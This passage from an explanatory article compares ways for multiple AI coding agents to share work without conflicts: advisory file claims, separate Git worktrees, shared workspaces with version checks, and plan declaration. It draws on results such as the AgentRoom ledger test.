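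1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For two agents and five files, this is 20%. For four agents, it is 81%.

The claims are advisory, so agents can write to files they haven't claimed. In two of six runs that Cho and Lee examined closely, agents fixed bugs in each other's files this way. A strict lock would have prevented those fixes. Claims also don't protect an agent that relies on another agent's file. If agent B had put the group limit in a new file, both agents would have held valid claims and the limit would still have been $20.

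Cho and Lee tested AgentRoom, mostly with pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, on a ten-minute task involving a financial ledger of at least 15 files. Another Sonnet model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| How the agents worked | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in separate copies, combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| Two agents with automatic merging only | 0.575 | 11 |
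| The same, with instructions to coordinate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

With automatic merging alone, two agents scored only slightly higher than a single agent working for the same length of time. Most of the remaining gain appeared when Cho and Lee added claims and messages, but there were so few runs that this increase could be due to chance. The average score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four. Cho and Lee don't know why, but the number of messages grew faster than the number of agents.

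### Separate copies or a shared workspace

The score for separate copies in the AgentRoom test is weak evidence of how well Git worktrees would perform, because Git would have reported a conflict when both agents had created the same file. Cho and Lee instead kept only the later version, so one agent could erase the other's main program file.

A test with worktrees had the opposite result. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager agent divided the work among several others. On Commit0-Lite, where agents implement Python libraries, agents in separate worktrees scored 59.1%, compared with 56.1% in a shared folder and 53.1% for a single agent. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the scores were 63.3%, 55.5% and 57.2%, in the same order. But the agents in the shared folder had only instructions to stay out of each other's way,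 with no claims or version checks to enforce them. Each study therefore compared its preferred method with a weak version of the alternative.

When agents work in separate copies, one agent's half-finished edit can't break another's tests, and no agent has to wait. But the agents discover incompatible decisions late. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) argues that such conflicts compound because no agent sees what the others are doing. Its system, STORM, keeps all agents in one workspace, rejects any write based on an outdated view, and has agents leave comments that explain the purpose of their code. In the example, a comment that all limits are now in cents would help agent B correct its own limit after the rejection.

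Agents can also compare plans before they start. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a system in which agents declare what they intend to change and what they assume, so that the system can detect incompatible plans. Agents A and B could still work in separate copies, but the system would detect that B's assumption that prices are in dollars conflicts with A's plan. This works only if B declares that assumption.

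For code, worktrees are a sensible default if the agents' tasks overlap little and the project has good tests. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends testing each branch before the merge and the combined program again afterwards. Only the second test could catch the $20 limit, since each agent's branch works correctly by itself. If the tasks depend heavily on each other, a shared workspace with version checks reveals conflicts sooner, when the agents have less work to redo.

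Agents can't work on separate copies of a live system. Two agents selling seats on the same flight could each copy the seat count, but they would still be selling the same seats, so they need one shared record with a commit guard.
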